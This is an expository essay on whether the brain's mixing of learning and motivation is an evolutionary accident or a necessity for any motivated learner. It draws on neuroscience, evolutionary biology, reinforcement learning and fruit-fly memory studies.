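# Is the brain's mixing of learning and motivation an accident of evolution or something any motivated learner needs?

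## The dispute and how it could be settled

An animal has to learn how its surroundings behave, and it has to want some things more than others. In brains, these two jobs share much of their machinery. Hunger, thirst, pain and the other drives (inborn sources of motivation, which make some outcomes rewarding or unpleasant without prior learning) reach circuits that also serve perception, memory and planning. The connection extends beyond the brain to the gut, the hormones and the body's energy supply. Few neuroscientists doubt that the overlap exists, but there is a dispute over why it does. The answer matters for attempts to build general intelligence in machines. Engineers can leave the overlap out if it is an accident of evolutionary history, but they will need to build in something like it if it solves a problem that any learner with drives must face.

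Hunger is a good example of the puzzle. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* (Kamath, Lodder and colleagues, 2025) found that hungry animals explore more and take more risks, and traced the change in exploration to dopamine, a chemical messenger, in one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. In fruit flies, according to the review *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila*, hunger signals temporarily reconfigure circuits inside and outside the brain, so the same input leads to different behaviour. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* recorded simultaneously from the frontal cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, hypothalamus and midbrain of mice facing conflicting needs. Firing rates appeared to shift together across many of these regions.

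Nobody has found a brain region that handles only motivation. In his *Précis on The Cognitive-Emotional Brain* (2015), Pessoa points out that the amygdala, popularly known as the brain's fear centre, also helps select which information gets further analysis, and that damage to it impairs people's performance on a gambling task and makes rats more impulsive. The hypothalamus comes closer to handling only motivation, but it also regulates hormones and produces bodily reactions and basic patterns of behaviour.

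The mixing is uneven across the brain, though. In the mouse experiments of *Stereotyped goal-directed manifold dynamics in the insular cortex*, a decoder trained on the insular cortex of thirsty mice identified trial outcomes in hungry mice 67 per cent of the time, against a chance level of roughly 12 to 15 per cent. A decoder trained on visual areas was right 11 per cent of the time, and activity in those areas mainly followed the visual cues, whatever the reward. Some parts of the brain evidently represent the animal's surroundings in a way that depends rather little on what the animal wants.

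The overlap between learning and motivation, here called entanglement, takes three forms. Learning and motivation can share brain regions, as in the amygdala. They can also share chemical signals. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, 2025) found that overlapping sets of dopamine neurons respond to food cues and water cues, and that switching on hunger-promoting neurons amplified only the response to food cues. Finally, learning and motivation can interact through loops that run between the brain and the rest of the body. *A Network Model of the Emotional Brain* (Pessoa, 2017) describes signals from the heart, lungs and gut that enter the brainstem and travel up to the hypothalamus, amygdala and cortex, while other pathways carry commands back down to the organs.

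To ask what any of this is for, it helps to borrow the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which reward trains an agent. Take a woman who has just moved to a new town and wants breakfast. Her reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens to her, so that warm bread scores high and a wet walk scores low. The value of a street is the reward she expects to follow from being in it. Her world model is what she has learned about how the town behaves: which street leads where, and which shops close on Mondays. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward she receives or newly expects and the reward she expected before. In the usual notation,

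$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $V(s)$ the value of the situation she was in, $V(s')$ the value of the one she is in now, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts what lies further off. Suppose she expects 5 from a street, and then a smell of baking raises her expectation to 8. Ignoring the discount, the error is +3, and it arrives before she has eaten anything. If the bakery turns out to be shut, the next error is −8. Learning consists in nudging the old value by a fraction of the error each time. If she has a stomach ache at noon, she also faces a problem of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier event (the bread, last night's fish) caused the later outcome.

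After a large breakfast, bread is worth less to a person, but the bakery is still on the same corner. In theory, then, hunger has to affect the reward function and the values that depend on it, but it need not affect the world model. In animals, hunger affects much more than the reward function and those values.

### The positions

The French biologist François Jacob made the classic argument that the brain is badly built. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, Jacob (1977) compared natural selection to a tinkerer, who makes something workable out of whatever is lying around, rather than an engineer, who works from a plan with materials and tools made for the job. Lungs, by his account, began as pouches in the gullet of fish that swallowed air in stagnant water. He thought the human brain was even less well integrated. Mammals kept an old structure that governed emotion and the internal organs, and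 added a neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain, which took over intellectual work but never gained full control of the older nervous and hormonal system. Jacob compared the result to a jet engine on an old horse cart, and he was not surprised that accidents and conflicts followed.

David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, extended the complaint to the brain's parts in *Brain Evolution and Human Cognition* (2008). A nerve cell, he said, fires at most about a thousand times a second, leaks signals to its neighbours, and on average releases its chemical message only about one time in three. He compared building a clever brain from such cells to building a Formula One car by adding pieces to a Model T Ford without taking anything off. He also cited the brain's two visual systems, one old and one new. He even explained memory as a result of this makeshift design. Some 23,000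 genes cannot specify some 500 trillion connections, so experience has to do the fine wiring, and a brain that experience can rewire has memory. This last argument is weaker than he supposes, because engineers who train artificial neural networks also let experience set the connections, although no genome limits them. They do so because nobody knows how to write the connections by hand.

The psychologist Gary Marcus calls the mind a kluge, by which he means a clumsy solution that nevertheless gets the job done. This is milder than the definition by Jackson Granholm, who popularised the word (more commonly spelled "kludge") in 1962. *Disassembling the Mind?* (2010) quotes him as defining it as "an ill-assorted collection of poorly matching parts, forming a distressing whole". In an interview with Marchant (2008), *Why our brains are so clumsy*, Marcus argued that evolution modifies what already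 exists, so it tends to make things better but doesn't guarantee the best result. He also said that he finds plenty of clumsiness when he looks for it in the human mind. His examples in *Kluge* include unreliable eyewitnesses and people throwing good money after bad.

Hardly anyone disputes the general argument, but the examples are contested. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, a review written from the vantage point of 2026, lists four things that an apparent flaw might be: a kludge, an adaptation that solves a problem the observer has missed, a trade-off in which improving one feature would worsen another, or a mismatch between an old strategy and a new environment. The reviewer complains that Marcus goes straight from finding an error to calling it a kludge. He compares human memory with a computer that gives each item an address and fetches it on demand, but leaves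 out the resources that storage requires, how long the search takes, and whether a system that stores everything can still generalise. The same complaint applies to the entanglement of learning and motivation. Hunger's interference with careful reasoning is a drawback of the arrangement, but it is little evidence of whether a better arrangement was available.

Jacob's history of the brain has held up less well than his general argument. He took it from the neuroanatomist Paul MacLean. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* recounts that MacLean's early theory of a "visceral brain" grew out of the odd mixtures of emotion and bodily sensation he saw in epileptic patients. Jacob cites a 1949 paper and describes two structures, one old and one new. MacLean later proposed three, the "triune brain": a reptilian core for movement and basic functions, a limbic system for emotion, and a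 cortex for thought. Linden's picture of the brain as an ice-cream cone, with scoops added over time, rests on the same idea of layers.

Neuroscientists have rejected the triune model, in which newer brain layers were added over older ones. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) gives three reasons. First, all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions in different proportions, much as an elephant's trunk is an enlarged snout rather than a new organ. Second, the supposed layers do not work independently, since emotional responses involve the cortex and brainstem as well as the limbic regions. Third, brain networks are always active and change only in their relative activity, so no fear circuit lies dormant until danger switches it on. The supposedly old part of the brain has also changed. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* reports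 structures that anatomists have not seen in other species. These findings refute the idea that a conflict between appetite and reason is a conflict between an old brain and a new one. They are compatible with Jacob's view of evolution as a tinkerer, because enlarging or shrinking a region still modifies an existing part. But the claim that a particular mixing of learning and motivation is a kludge now needs an argument specific to that case.

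Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the layers and nearly every other partition of the brain. He holds that "emotion" and "cognition" may serve as labels for behaviour but do not correspond to separate parts of the brain. His evidence is mostly about wiring. He cites a study of macaques that found a core of 17 cortical regions in which 92 per cent of all possible connections were present. Almost the whole cortex projects to the striatum, and loops through the thalamus lead back to the cortex. Networks overlap, and a region's membership in them shifts with the task, so a map of fixed modules would quickly be out of date.

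Pessoa (2018) argues in *Robot cognition requires machines that both think and feel* that emotion supplies urgency when a situation calls for it. His example is crossing a desert in an unreliable car that breaks down in the hottest hours of the day. The Conscious Entities blog post *Getting Emotional* (2018) replied that its writer knew of no practical task in AI for which emotion looked necessary. That seems right about the desert example, since a program can rank its tasks by deadline without feeling anything. Pessoa's stronger argument is that adding an emotion module to a robot misses the point, because the significance of things should enter every computation and the architecture should be "strongly non-modular". He makes it in an essay excerpted on Deric Bownds' MindBlog in *Do intelligent robots need emotion?* (2017).

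A wiring diagram is not enough to support that conclusion. In *Luiz Pessoa's The Entangled Brain*, a largely admiring review, De Brigard (2024) notes that an analysis can still give each part its own function when the parts are densely connected in both directions. A heart and a pair of lungs depend on each other at every moment, yet physiologists can tell pumping from gas exchange. Even if no such analysis worked for brains, that alone would not show that a robot must be built the same way.

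Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks there is at least one good way to divide the brain. In *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes divides it by where its content comes from. The learning subsystem, more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. It starts with random settings and useless outputs, and learns within the animal's lifetime. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds what the genome specifies in advance, such as how to vomit, when to raise goosebumps and which tastes are good. It can act by itself, as when a mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead. It also sends rewards and other teaching signals to the learning subsystem, and Byrnes uses this to explain how broadly similar learning algorithms produce squirrel behaviour in squirrels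 and human behaviour in humans. The steering subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or soy sauce, so any drive that concerns such things needs some way to connect the steering subsystem to those concepts.

Byrnes admits that this sounds like the triune brain, but he does not divide the brain into old and new parts. On his account, the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had a simple learning subsystem and a simple steering subsystem to supervise it, and both have since grown more elaborate. If he is right, much of what Pessoa describes as mixing is signaling between two systems with distinct jobs, and one can ask what each signal is for. However, the division is a hypothesis about where learning happens, and it depends on whether areas such as the amygdala start out empty.

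### Four possible verdicts

The dispute arises partly because people ask for a yes or a no, when four answers are possible for any given piece of entanglement. The eye, which Jacob discusses, can illustrate all four. A kludge works, but it exists because of how it arose. For example, the light-sensitive cells of the vertebrate retina point away from the light, whereas those of the octopus point towards it. A cost-driven solution is a good design under biological limits such as scarce energy or a small genome, but perhaps pointless without them. Human eyes save nerve tissue by seeing sharply only in a small central patch. A replaceable solution solves a real problem that other mechanisms could also solve. Lenses form images, but so do pinholes and bundles of tubes. A functional necessity is something that every agent of a given kind must do in some form to do its task well. Any animal that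 hunts by sight, for example, must have some means of telling where light comes from.

Showing that a motivated learner needs some function does not show that it needs the tissue or chemical that carries out that function in the brain. Arbib and Fellous (2004) separated the role of emotion in communication from its role in organising behaviour (choosing actions, directing attention and learning). They expected robots to need patterns of coordination suited to their own niche, and said that not all emotions need be like human ones. Pessoa could therefore be right that significance must inform perception and planning, even if dopamine, the amygdala and the racing heart are all replaceable.

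A function can also be necessary for only part of an agent's life. Byrnes expects that any brain-like general intelligence will need a curiosity drive early in training, when it knows nothing and has no reason to look for information. Later it could probably do without the drive, because it will have learned that seeking information helps it achieve its other goals. He suspects that curiosity alone would not be enough, since a learner might study patterns in clouds forever and ignore people and technology, and he cites evidence that newborns are innately drawn to faces and speech.

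People also often talk past each other because the claim that an agent without human emotions "would not work" is ambiguous. It may mean that the agent would be less able, or that it would not care about what people care about. Byrnes separates these meanings. He thinks a steering subsystem plausibly needs curiosity for general intelligence, but he classes hunger, fear of spiders and the social instincts behind guilt, love and fairness as things that humans have and an engineer could omit. His main evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social instincts and still understand the world, themselves and language. This evidence is thin, and rests partly on his acquaintance with a couple of such people. It does show that someone can lack a large part of human values without an obvious loss of intelligence. But these people had all their other drives intact,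 so it doesn't show what would happen to a learner with no inborn drives at all.

### The tests, and where each fails

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg present a test for judging proposals to enhance humans with drugs or genes. The test, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge, asks why humans have not already evolved the supposed improvement. They accept three kinds of answer.

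Changing an evolved trait could be an improvement for three reasons. First, conditions may have changed since the trait evolved. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, so a brain that needed even more was a disadvantage when food was scarce but may be worth having now that food is plentiful. Second, our aims may differ from reproductive success, so we may want a change even if it lowers fitness. Third, evolution may have been unable to produce the better design. Cells cannot make silicon chips, for example. A smaller appendix becomes infected more easily than a large one, so selection may be unable to eliminate the organ gradually even if having none would be best. Selection can also be slow. A new gene that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations to spread from one person in ten thousand to half the population.

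These answers fit the verdicts fairly well. Changed conditions suggest a cost-driven solution, an evolutionary dead end suggests a kludge, and a difference in aims points to the gap between ability and values. If no answer comes to mind, it is sensible to conclude that the feature has a use nobody has noticed. An updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), compares this to the case of G. K. Chesterton's reformer, who may not clear away a fence until he can say why somebody put it there. The paper uses sleep as a cautionary example. Sleep looks like a way to save energy, which modern people have plenty of, but it also does other things that a drug to shorten it might disrupt.

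The challenge is weaker for engineered agents than it looks. A designer who starts from scratch has different materials, a different energy budget and different aims than evolution had, so all three answers are nearly always available. But an answer removes only one reason to doubt a cleaner design, because it explains how evolution could have missed the design without showing whether it works.

Independent evolution offers firmer evidence. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately but work in almost the same way. Their shared features are probably there because seeing requires them, while differences such as the direction the retina faces are probably accidents of history. If insects and mammals had separately evolved brains in which hunger adjusts learning, that would be strong evidence against the mixing being an accident. But they may have inherited it from a common ancestor. Flies share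 many of their chemical signals for hunger and satiety with other animals, and Byrnes argues that the fly's mushroom body, where it learns about odours, has the same evolutionary origin as the human cortex. In that case flies and mammals count as only one instance, inherited from a creature that lived some 700 million years ago. The similarity might have persisted because it is useful or merely because something so basic is hard to change. Even a clear case of independent evolution wouldn't show that every motivated learner needs the feature, because every animal has had to find food and build its brain from a genome, and the feature could be a result of those constraints.

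Experimenters can also remove or silence a part of the brain and see what fails, but the results don't show how a brain designed without that part would work. A part can look dispensable because the brain compensated for its absence as it grew. Pessoa notes that in people born without the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, the activity of brain regions at rest is coordinated in much the same pattern as in other people. A part can also look indispensable because the rest of the brain developed with it in place. In macaques, chemically silencing the amygdala disturbed the coordination among other regions that the experimenters had not touched.

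Artificial agents avoid that difficulty because researchers can train them from the start both with and without the feature. Jeffrey Elman did this in 1993 for a supposed defect, the short memory of small children. According to the review of Marcus's book, his neural network failed to learn the grammar of its training sentences when it had a large memory from the beginning. When he made it forget everything after a few words and then lengthened its memory in stages, it learned the basic rules first and eventually learned more than the unrestricted network. This suggested that short memory was necessary, but present-day language models learn grammar with thousands of words in view from early in training. At most, then, Elman had found a replaceable solution that suited small networks like his. A single agent that does well without a feature can refute the claim that the feature is necessary,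 but such comparisons cannot fully establish necessity, because a better substitute may turn up later.

Only a mathematical proof covers all designs at once. A small one shows how far that gets. Put an agent at a fork, with food on the left and water on the right. Half the time it needs food and half the time water, nothing outside it reveals which, and it earns 1 for reaching what it needs and 0 otherwise. If its choice takes no account of its need, it goes left with some fixed probability $p$ and earns on average

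$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $p$ may be. An agent that takes its need into account earns 1. So information about need must reach choice, in a rat or a robot, and no amount of skill at learning will make up for its absence. The proof is silent about the route, which could be a hormone or a number in a register. Nor does it show that need must reach perception or memory. An agent that cannot look at everything or store everything might well do better if need also guided what it looked at and what it kept, but proving that would mean writing those limits into the assumptions, and somebody would then have to check whether the machine in question has them.

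## How history, growth and energy costs can tangle circuits

Any agent's needs have to influence its choices. In animals, the state of the body also affects which memories form, and even how finely the visual cortex distinguishes patterns. Some of these links may be useful to any learner. But brains also have a long evolutionary history, grow from a small genome and run on limited energy, and each of these can link circuits in ways an engineer would have no reason to copy.

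### Old loops with later uses

Evolution, which Jacob compared to a tinkerer, cannot scrap a brain and start again, because every animal along the way has to stay alive. Cisek (2019) adds, in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, that evolution alters how embryos develop, and that a change that disturbs later stages of development rarely survives. Most sensible designs therefore never come up for selection. For this reason Cisek, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, tries to explain the brain by reconstructing the order in which its parts appeared, a method he calls phylogenetic refinement. Every mechanism in the theory has to be a modification of an earlier one.

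His account begins more than 750 million years ago, with an animal shaped like an upside-down cup. Nerve cells at the closed end sensed chemicals and light and released hormones, while a ring of nerve cells around the opening controlled contractions. When the animal was short of nutrients and food was present, the contractions drew in water, which the animal filtered. If it was short of nutrients but found no food, a different pattern of contractions moved it elsewhere. Both actions tended to remove the condition that triggered them. Hunger and the presence of food formed a single trigger, and the animal needed no separate record of its surroundings.

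Dopamine seems to have been part of such loops from early on. In roundworms, flatworms, molluscs and vertebrates, its release is related to food intake and keeps the animal searching nearby. When intake falls, dopamine falls too and the animal travels further. The extra exploring that Kamath and colleagues saw in hungry animals fits this pattern. Cisek (2022), in *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, proposes that early vertebrates then used dopamine for a second purpose. Its steady level had signalled the average rate of intake, and short bursts came to signal sudden rises. These bursts could strengthen whatever action had just succeeded. Around the same time, part of the hypothalamus expanded into the forebrain. One region of it specialised in exploiting nearby food. Another guided long-range searching and later became the hippocampus, which mammals rely on to remember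 places.

If Cisek is right, learning and motivation began as one system for finding food and have since partly separated, so it is misleading to ask how motivation got mixed into learning. That history would explain why they share many brain regions and chemicals, without assuming that the sharing is good design.

Cisek calls his sequence hypothetical because brains of that age left no tissue to examine. He infers it from living animals such as the lamprey, a jawless fish, and the lancelet, a small relative of the vertebrates. The evidence is better for dopamine's role in foraging than for the cup-shaped animal, because that role appears in such distantly related species. The more serious difficulty is that a historical origin does not make an arrangement arbitrary. An animal can recognise a sudden rise in intake only by comparing it with the average, so it made sense for a chemical that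 already signalled the average to signal the rise too.

Cisek thinks that asking what design would be best is a poor guide to the brain, yet one of his best explanations relies on that question. A fish with a threat on either side can average the two escape directions and get away from both. If it averages the directions of two pieces of food, it swims between them and eats neither, so the circuit for approach needs a way for one target to suppress the other. A robot that collects objects faces the same problem. The need for suppression therefore comes from the task, although history determined which cells provide it in a fish.

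### Dependence without gain

Evolution can also make parts depend on each other when the dependence has no use. Biologists call this constructive neutral evolution, and *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (Catherall-Ostler and Dixit, 2025) explains how it works. Suppose protein A works unaided, and protein B, which has its own job, happens to stick to A without any effect. A mutation then deforms A. Selection would normally remove the mutation, but B holds A in its working shape, so the mutation does no harm and can spread through the population by chance. A now needs B, although the cell works no better than before.

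The process is easier to repeat than to reverse, because only undoing that particular mutation would make A independent of B again, whereas many other mutations could make A rely on B more. Over time, the added complexity can become extreme. *Trypanosoma brucei*, the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, uses more than 1,000 guide molecules and 70 proteins to correct the messages copied from some of its genes, at over 3,000 places. These corrections only restore the messages to what they were before the genes decayed.

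Biologists have reproduced one such case in the laboratory. Yeast cells acidify some of their compartments with a pump that contains a rotating ring of proteins. According to the review *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, most complex cells build this ring from two kinds of protein, but fungi need three. The third arose when a gene was duplicated in an ancestor of the fungi. For *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012), Finnigan and colleagues resurrected the proteins from before and after the duplication and tested them in living yeast. The protein from before the duplication could fill the positions of both its descendants. Each descendant had since lost a different surface for binding to neighbouring proteins, so neither could replace the other. When the researchers introduced a single historical mutation from each line into the ancestral proteins,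 the yeast needed all three kinds.

So the ring became more complicated because its parts became less versatile, as Zimmer (2012) explains in *Resurrecting evolution to solve an 800 million year old puzzle*. Joseph Thornton, whose laboratory led the work, described such machines as "groups of molecules that happen to stick to each other" in the University of Chicago's *Scientists use 'molecular time travel' to recreate evolution of complexity* (2012). This may be fairly common, since *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* reports at least eight other duplications that seem to have followed the same course.

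Doolittle (2012), in *A ratchet for protein complexity*, concedes that nobody can ever prove that the third protein brought no subtle advantage, but he thinks neutrality is the most reasonable assumption until somebody finds one. That is fair for a ring that does what its simpler ancestor did, but it would be less fair for haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood. A useless dependence can be the first step towards a useful one. According to the 2021 review, haemoglobin's ancestral protein may have begun to pair up without any benefit, but the molecule gained useful properties as soon as the pairs joined into fours.

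Catherall-Ostler and Dixit suggest that nerve cells and glands could mask each other's defects just as proteins do. For example, a memory circuit might keep its own activity steady in an animal whose meals release a hormone that also happens to steady the circuit. A mutation that weakened the circuit's own control would do no harm as long as the animal ate regularly. Once the mutation had spread, memory would need the hormone. An experimenter who blocked the hormone would see memory fail, and might well conclude that evolution had linked feeding to memory because the link was useful.

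The example is imaginary, and the paper presents its extension to behaviour as a hypothesis that still needs testing. It also gives a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Whole behaviours use more energy than a chance contact between two molecules, so fewer changes to them can be truly neutral. This suggests that such accidents could easily explain why a circuit depends on one chemical messenger and not another. They are a poor explanation for a link that puts the animal at a large disadvantage, because selection would have tended to remove it.

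### Selection can also pull circuits apart

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a tangled circuit on 100 cells of a chip whose connections a computer could rewrite. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, one with ten times the frequency of the other, without a clock to time them. Thompson started from random wiring, tested each version on the real chip, and bred new versions from the better ones. After several thousand generations the circuit worked almost perfectly. He then disabled cells to see which ones it needed. Disabling most of them made no difference, but the circuit worked less well without a few others that had no wired path to the output.

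These cells presumably affected their neighbours through the power supply or some other electrical side effect. No engineer would have planned this, and the design worked less well when Thompson moved it to another patch of the same chip. Selection had tested only the output, so any influence that improved the output could become part of the mechanism. Brains have many such side channels, including chemicals that drift beyond their targets and a shared blood supply.

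Other simulations show what can keep circuits divided into distinct parts. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved small logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to detect whether the first two inputs differed from each other *and* the last two did as well. Circuits that evolved towards this goal alone solved it with wiring that had no clear divisions. In other runs, the experimenters switched the goal between this "and" version and an "or" version every 20 generations. These circuits evolved one part for each pair of inputs and another that combined the answers, and they adapted quickly after each switch. This structure did not evolve when the goals had nothing in common.

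Penalizing connections can have the same effect without any change of goal. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small neural networks to detect, from eight pixels, whether there was a certain kind of object on the left and another on the right. They selected some networks for accuracy alone and others for both accuracy and minimal wiring. After 25,000 generations, the second group scored 0.42 on a standard measure of modularity, compared with 0.18 for the first. The second group also adapted faster to new tasks. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection penalty also leads networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy, which makes them even more adaptable.

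*Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints*, a paper from October 2026, lists the energy that working synapses consume and the limited room for fibres among the reasons neurons represent only some of what reaches the senses. Animals also have goals that change while their surroundings stay much the same. A rat may be hungry in the morning and thirsty at noon, while the stream stays in the same place. Kashtan and Alon's simulated circuits became modular under similar conditions, so one might expect brains to keep the map of the stream well separated from the need for water. Where brains still mix the two, the simulations are slight evidence that the mixing is not purely an accident.

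These simulations are only slight evidence about animal brains, though. Their goals changed between generations, whereas a single rat has to cope with hunger and thirst on the same day. The networks were tiny, had no drives and did not learn within a lifetime. The experimenters also chose tasks that divide neatly into halves, and nobody knows whether a living animal's tasks do. Most importantly, modularity was measured only from the wiring. A hormone in the bloodstream reaches every cell without wiring, so a brain could score as highly modular while a single chemical altered all its modules at once. If wiring takes a lot of energy, evolution might even favour such chemicals over dedicated fibres.

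A larger and more recent model shows how much the brain's energy needs can matter to a design. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* describes image-recognition networks in which neighbouring units respond to similar things, as they do in the visual cortex. They recognised images no better than standard convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. But the researchers estimated that the standard networks would need over ten times as much energy if real neurons ran them. Most of the saving came from local connections, since networks that had these but no brain-like map used nearly as little energy. The map reduced energy use a little further. If the same holds for the cortex, its maps are a way to save energy. An engineer whose chips have different energy needs would gain no accuracy by copying them.

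### A genome too small for the wiring

Brains also have to grow. Linden's figure of some 500 trillion connections in a human brain makes it easy to see the difficulty. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and it takes about 36 bits, or yes-or-no answers, to pick out one of them as the target of a connection. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which holds 2 bits. A complete list of targets would therefore need

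$$5 \times 10^{14} \times 36 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{16}\ \text{bits},$$

while the whole genome holds

$$3 \times 10^{9} \times 2 = 6 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits}.$$

The genome is about three million times too small to list the target of every connection, even if it encoded nothing else. Some animals don't have this problem. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections, so a list of targets would take about 63,000 bits. Its genome has about 100 million letters, enough to hold that list three thousand times over.

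This arithmetic assumes that any neuron might connect to any other, with no pattern. Patterns take much less information to specify. For example, "Connect each cell to its neighbours" is a short instruction however many cells there are. So the figures show that genes must specify the human brain through general rules for growth, learning or both, not that genes leave it blank at birth.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from highly structured wiring present at birth, not from clever learning. This wiring lets animals do a great deal right away and learn the rest quickly. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of newly hatched turtles that head for the sea and mice that react to a looming shape. The genome has to encode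 the wiring behind such abilities in a small set of rules, and Zador thinks artificial networks might learn faster if their designers did something similar.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), on which Zador also worked, tested this. A small network, standing in for the genome, took the labels of any two neurons in a larger network and gave the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the larger network on a task, then adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting connections as closely as possible. When the small network was hundreds of times smaller than the wiring it described, or smaller still, some of the larger networks built from it did nearly as well before any training as they would have done after it. The compressed networks also transferred better to new tasks on complex problems, though not on simple ones. The researchers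 conclude that the bottleneck acts as a regulariser, meaning it favours simple solutions over ones that fit the quirks of a particular set of examples.

Signals that reach many cells at once suit a genome that works through general rules. It takes few instructions to grow a small cluster of dopamine cells with branches all over the striatum and give each receiving cell the same rule for responding. Separate lines for hunger, surprise and effort would take more. This may partly explain why a few chemicals serve so many purposes in the brain, although nobody has measured how much genome the sharing saves. Because genes work through general rules, they also cannot easily specify anything an animal learns only after birth, such as what its own nest looks like.

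People who design learning machines face only some of these constraints. A computer can store each connection in a large network separately and send each one its own correction, so it does not need to use one signal for several jobs to save space. But designers also rely on a short program that applies one learning rule everywhere. Machines may therefore share the benefit of simple, reusable circuits, though probably not the advantage of using the same chemicals for several purposes.

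### Paying for memories

The clearest link between the body's energy reserves and learning comes from fruit flies. Plaçais and Preat (2013), in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, taught flies to avoid an odour by pairing it with electric shocks. Several rounds of training with rests in between normally produce a long-term memory, which requires the fly to make new proteins. Rounds without rests produce a memory that uses less energy, needs no new protein and fades sooner. Flies starved for 21 hours still remembered the odour a day after training with rests, but they had formed the kind of memory that needs no new protein. A drug that blocks protein production impaired memory in fed flies but not in starved ones.

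Two pairs of dopamine neurons control the switch. In fed flies, their activity rises and falls in slow waves during the rests, and starvation largely flattens the waves. Plaçais and Preat trained starved flies carrying an added gene that let warm air activate these neurons and one other pair, and they warmed the flies for a minute after each round. Long-term memory came back, but the flies then died about 30 per cent sooner when left without food and water. Warming did not shorten the lives of untrained flies, or of flies that received odours and shocks at separate times and so had nothing to associate. The memory itself had therefore used up energy that the trained flies needed.

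Hunger doesn't simply reduce learning, however. Starved flies readily form long-term memories of food after a single round of training, presumably because a fly that learns about sugar has just eaten some. *Compensatory enhancement of input maintains aversive dopaminergic reinforcement in hungry Drosophila* found that flies deprived of food for 24 hours did slightly better than fed flies on a shock memory tested straight after training. Three hours of feeding removed this advantage, and thirst did not produce it. *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory* (Silva, Mantha and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons in the memory centre of starved flies switch to another fuel, ketone bodies, to keep forming memories of unpleasant events. For food memories, the size of the fly's energy stores also matters. *Octopamine integrates the status of internal energy supply*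 found that the length of starvation determines whether flies form short-lived or longer-lasting food memories, and traced this to octopamine, an insect relative of noradrenaline. *Hungry for Knowledge* (December 2025) also links octopamine to the better odour learning of hungry animals.

Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum (2024), in *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, asked whether a fly ought to behave like this. In their model a simulated fly meets a dangerous odour every day and can learn to avoid it. The cheap memory costs nothing but fades, so that flies which used it alone never avoided the odour much more than 70 per cent of the time. Long-term memory brought almost perfect avoidance within about four days, and drained the reserve. The flies had no reward to collect except staying alive. Their daily risk of death from starvation was

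$$h = e^{-3.9M}$$

where $M$ is the energy reserve, from 0 for empty to 1 for full. The figure 3.9 gives a well-fed fly a life of about 50 days.

Long-term learning is riskier for a fly with a smaller energy reserve. In one version of the model, each act of long-term learning uses a tenth of a full reserve. This raises the daily risk of starving from 2 to 3 per cent for a fly with a full reserve, and from 14 to 21 per cent for a fly with half a reserve, an increase seven times as large. The hungrier fly also benefits less from the memory, because it will probably die soon and so has fewer days left to avoid the odour. Flies that chose between the two kinds of memory according to their reserve and their reward prediction error lived longer than flies that always used one kind.

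This comes close to showing that some link is necessary, but only under the model's assumptions that learning draws on a limited store and that the agent's survival depends on the same store. The model also assumes that risk rises steeply when reserves are low, and Jiang and colleagues knew of no experiment that had measured this. Like the proof about food and water, the model doesn't specify how the information travels.

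The mechanism in real flies looks much less orderly. Francés, Comyn and colleagues (2026), in *Aversive learning hijacks a brain sugar sensor to consolidate memory*, studied neurons in the fly's brain that detect fructose, a sugar whose level rises after a meal. In a fed fly, other signals keep these neurons quiet. Training with shocks and rests temporarily lifts that restraint, even though the flies are well fed and the task has nothing to do with eating. The neurons then behave as they would in a fasting fly, and the fly's appetite for sugar rises sharply. When the fly next eats sugar, the neurons respond and trigger the release of a hormone that consolidates the memory. ESPCI Paris, the researchers' institute, adds in its summary, *When learning makes the Brain Hungry*, that flies deprived of food at the critical time form weaker long-term memories. It cautions that the findings do not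 apply directly to the human brain.

Here learning changes hunger, whereas usually hunger changes learning. Long-term memory takes a lot of energy, so it makes sense for the fly to eat before forming one. But an engineer would have the fly check its energy supply directly, without first making a well-fed fly register as hungry. Most likely, a system for remembering food already connected sugar to memory, and evolution reused it for other memories by triggering the same state. If so, the energy check is a sensible response to scarcity and the false hunger is a kludge, though both may involve the same few cells.

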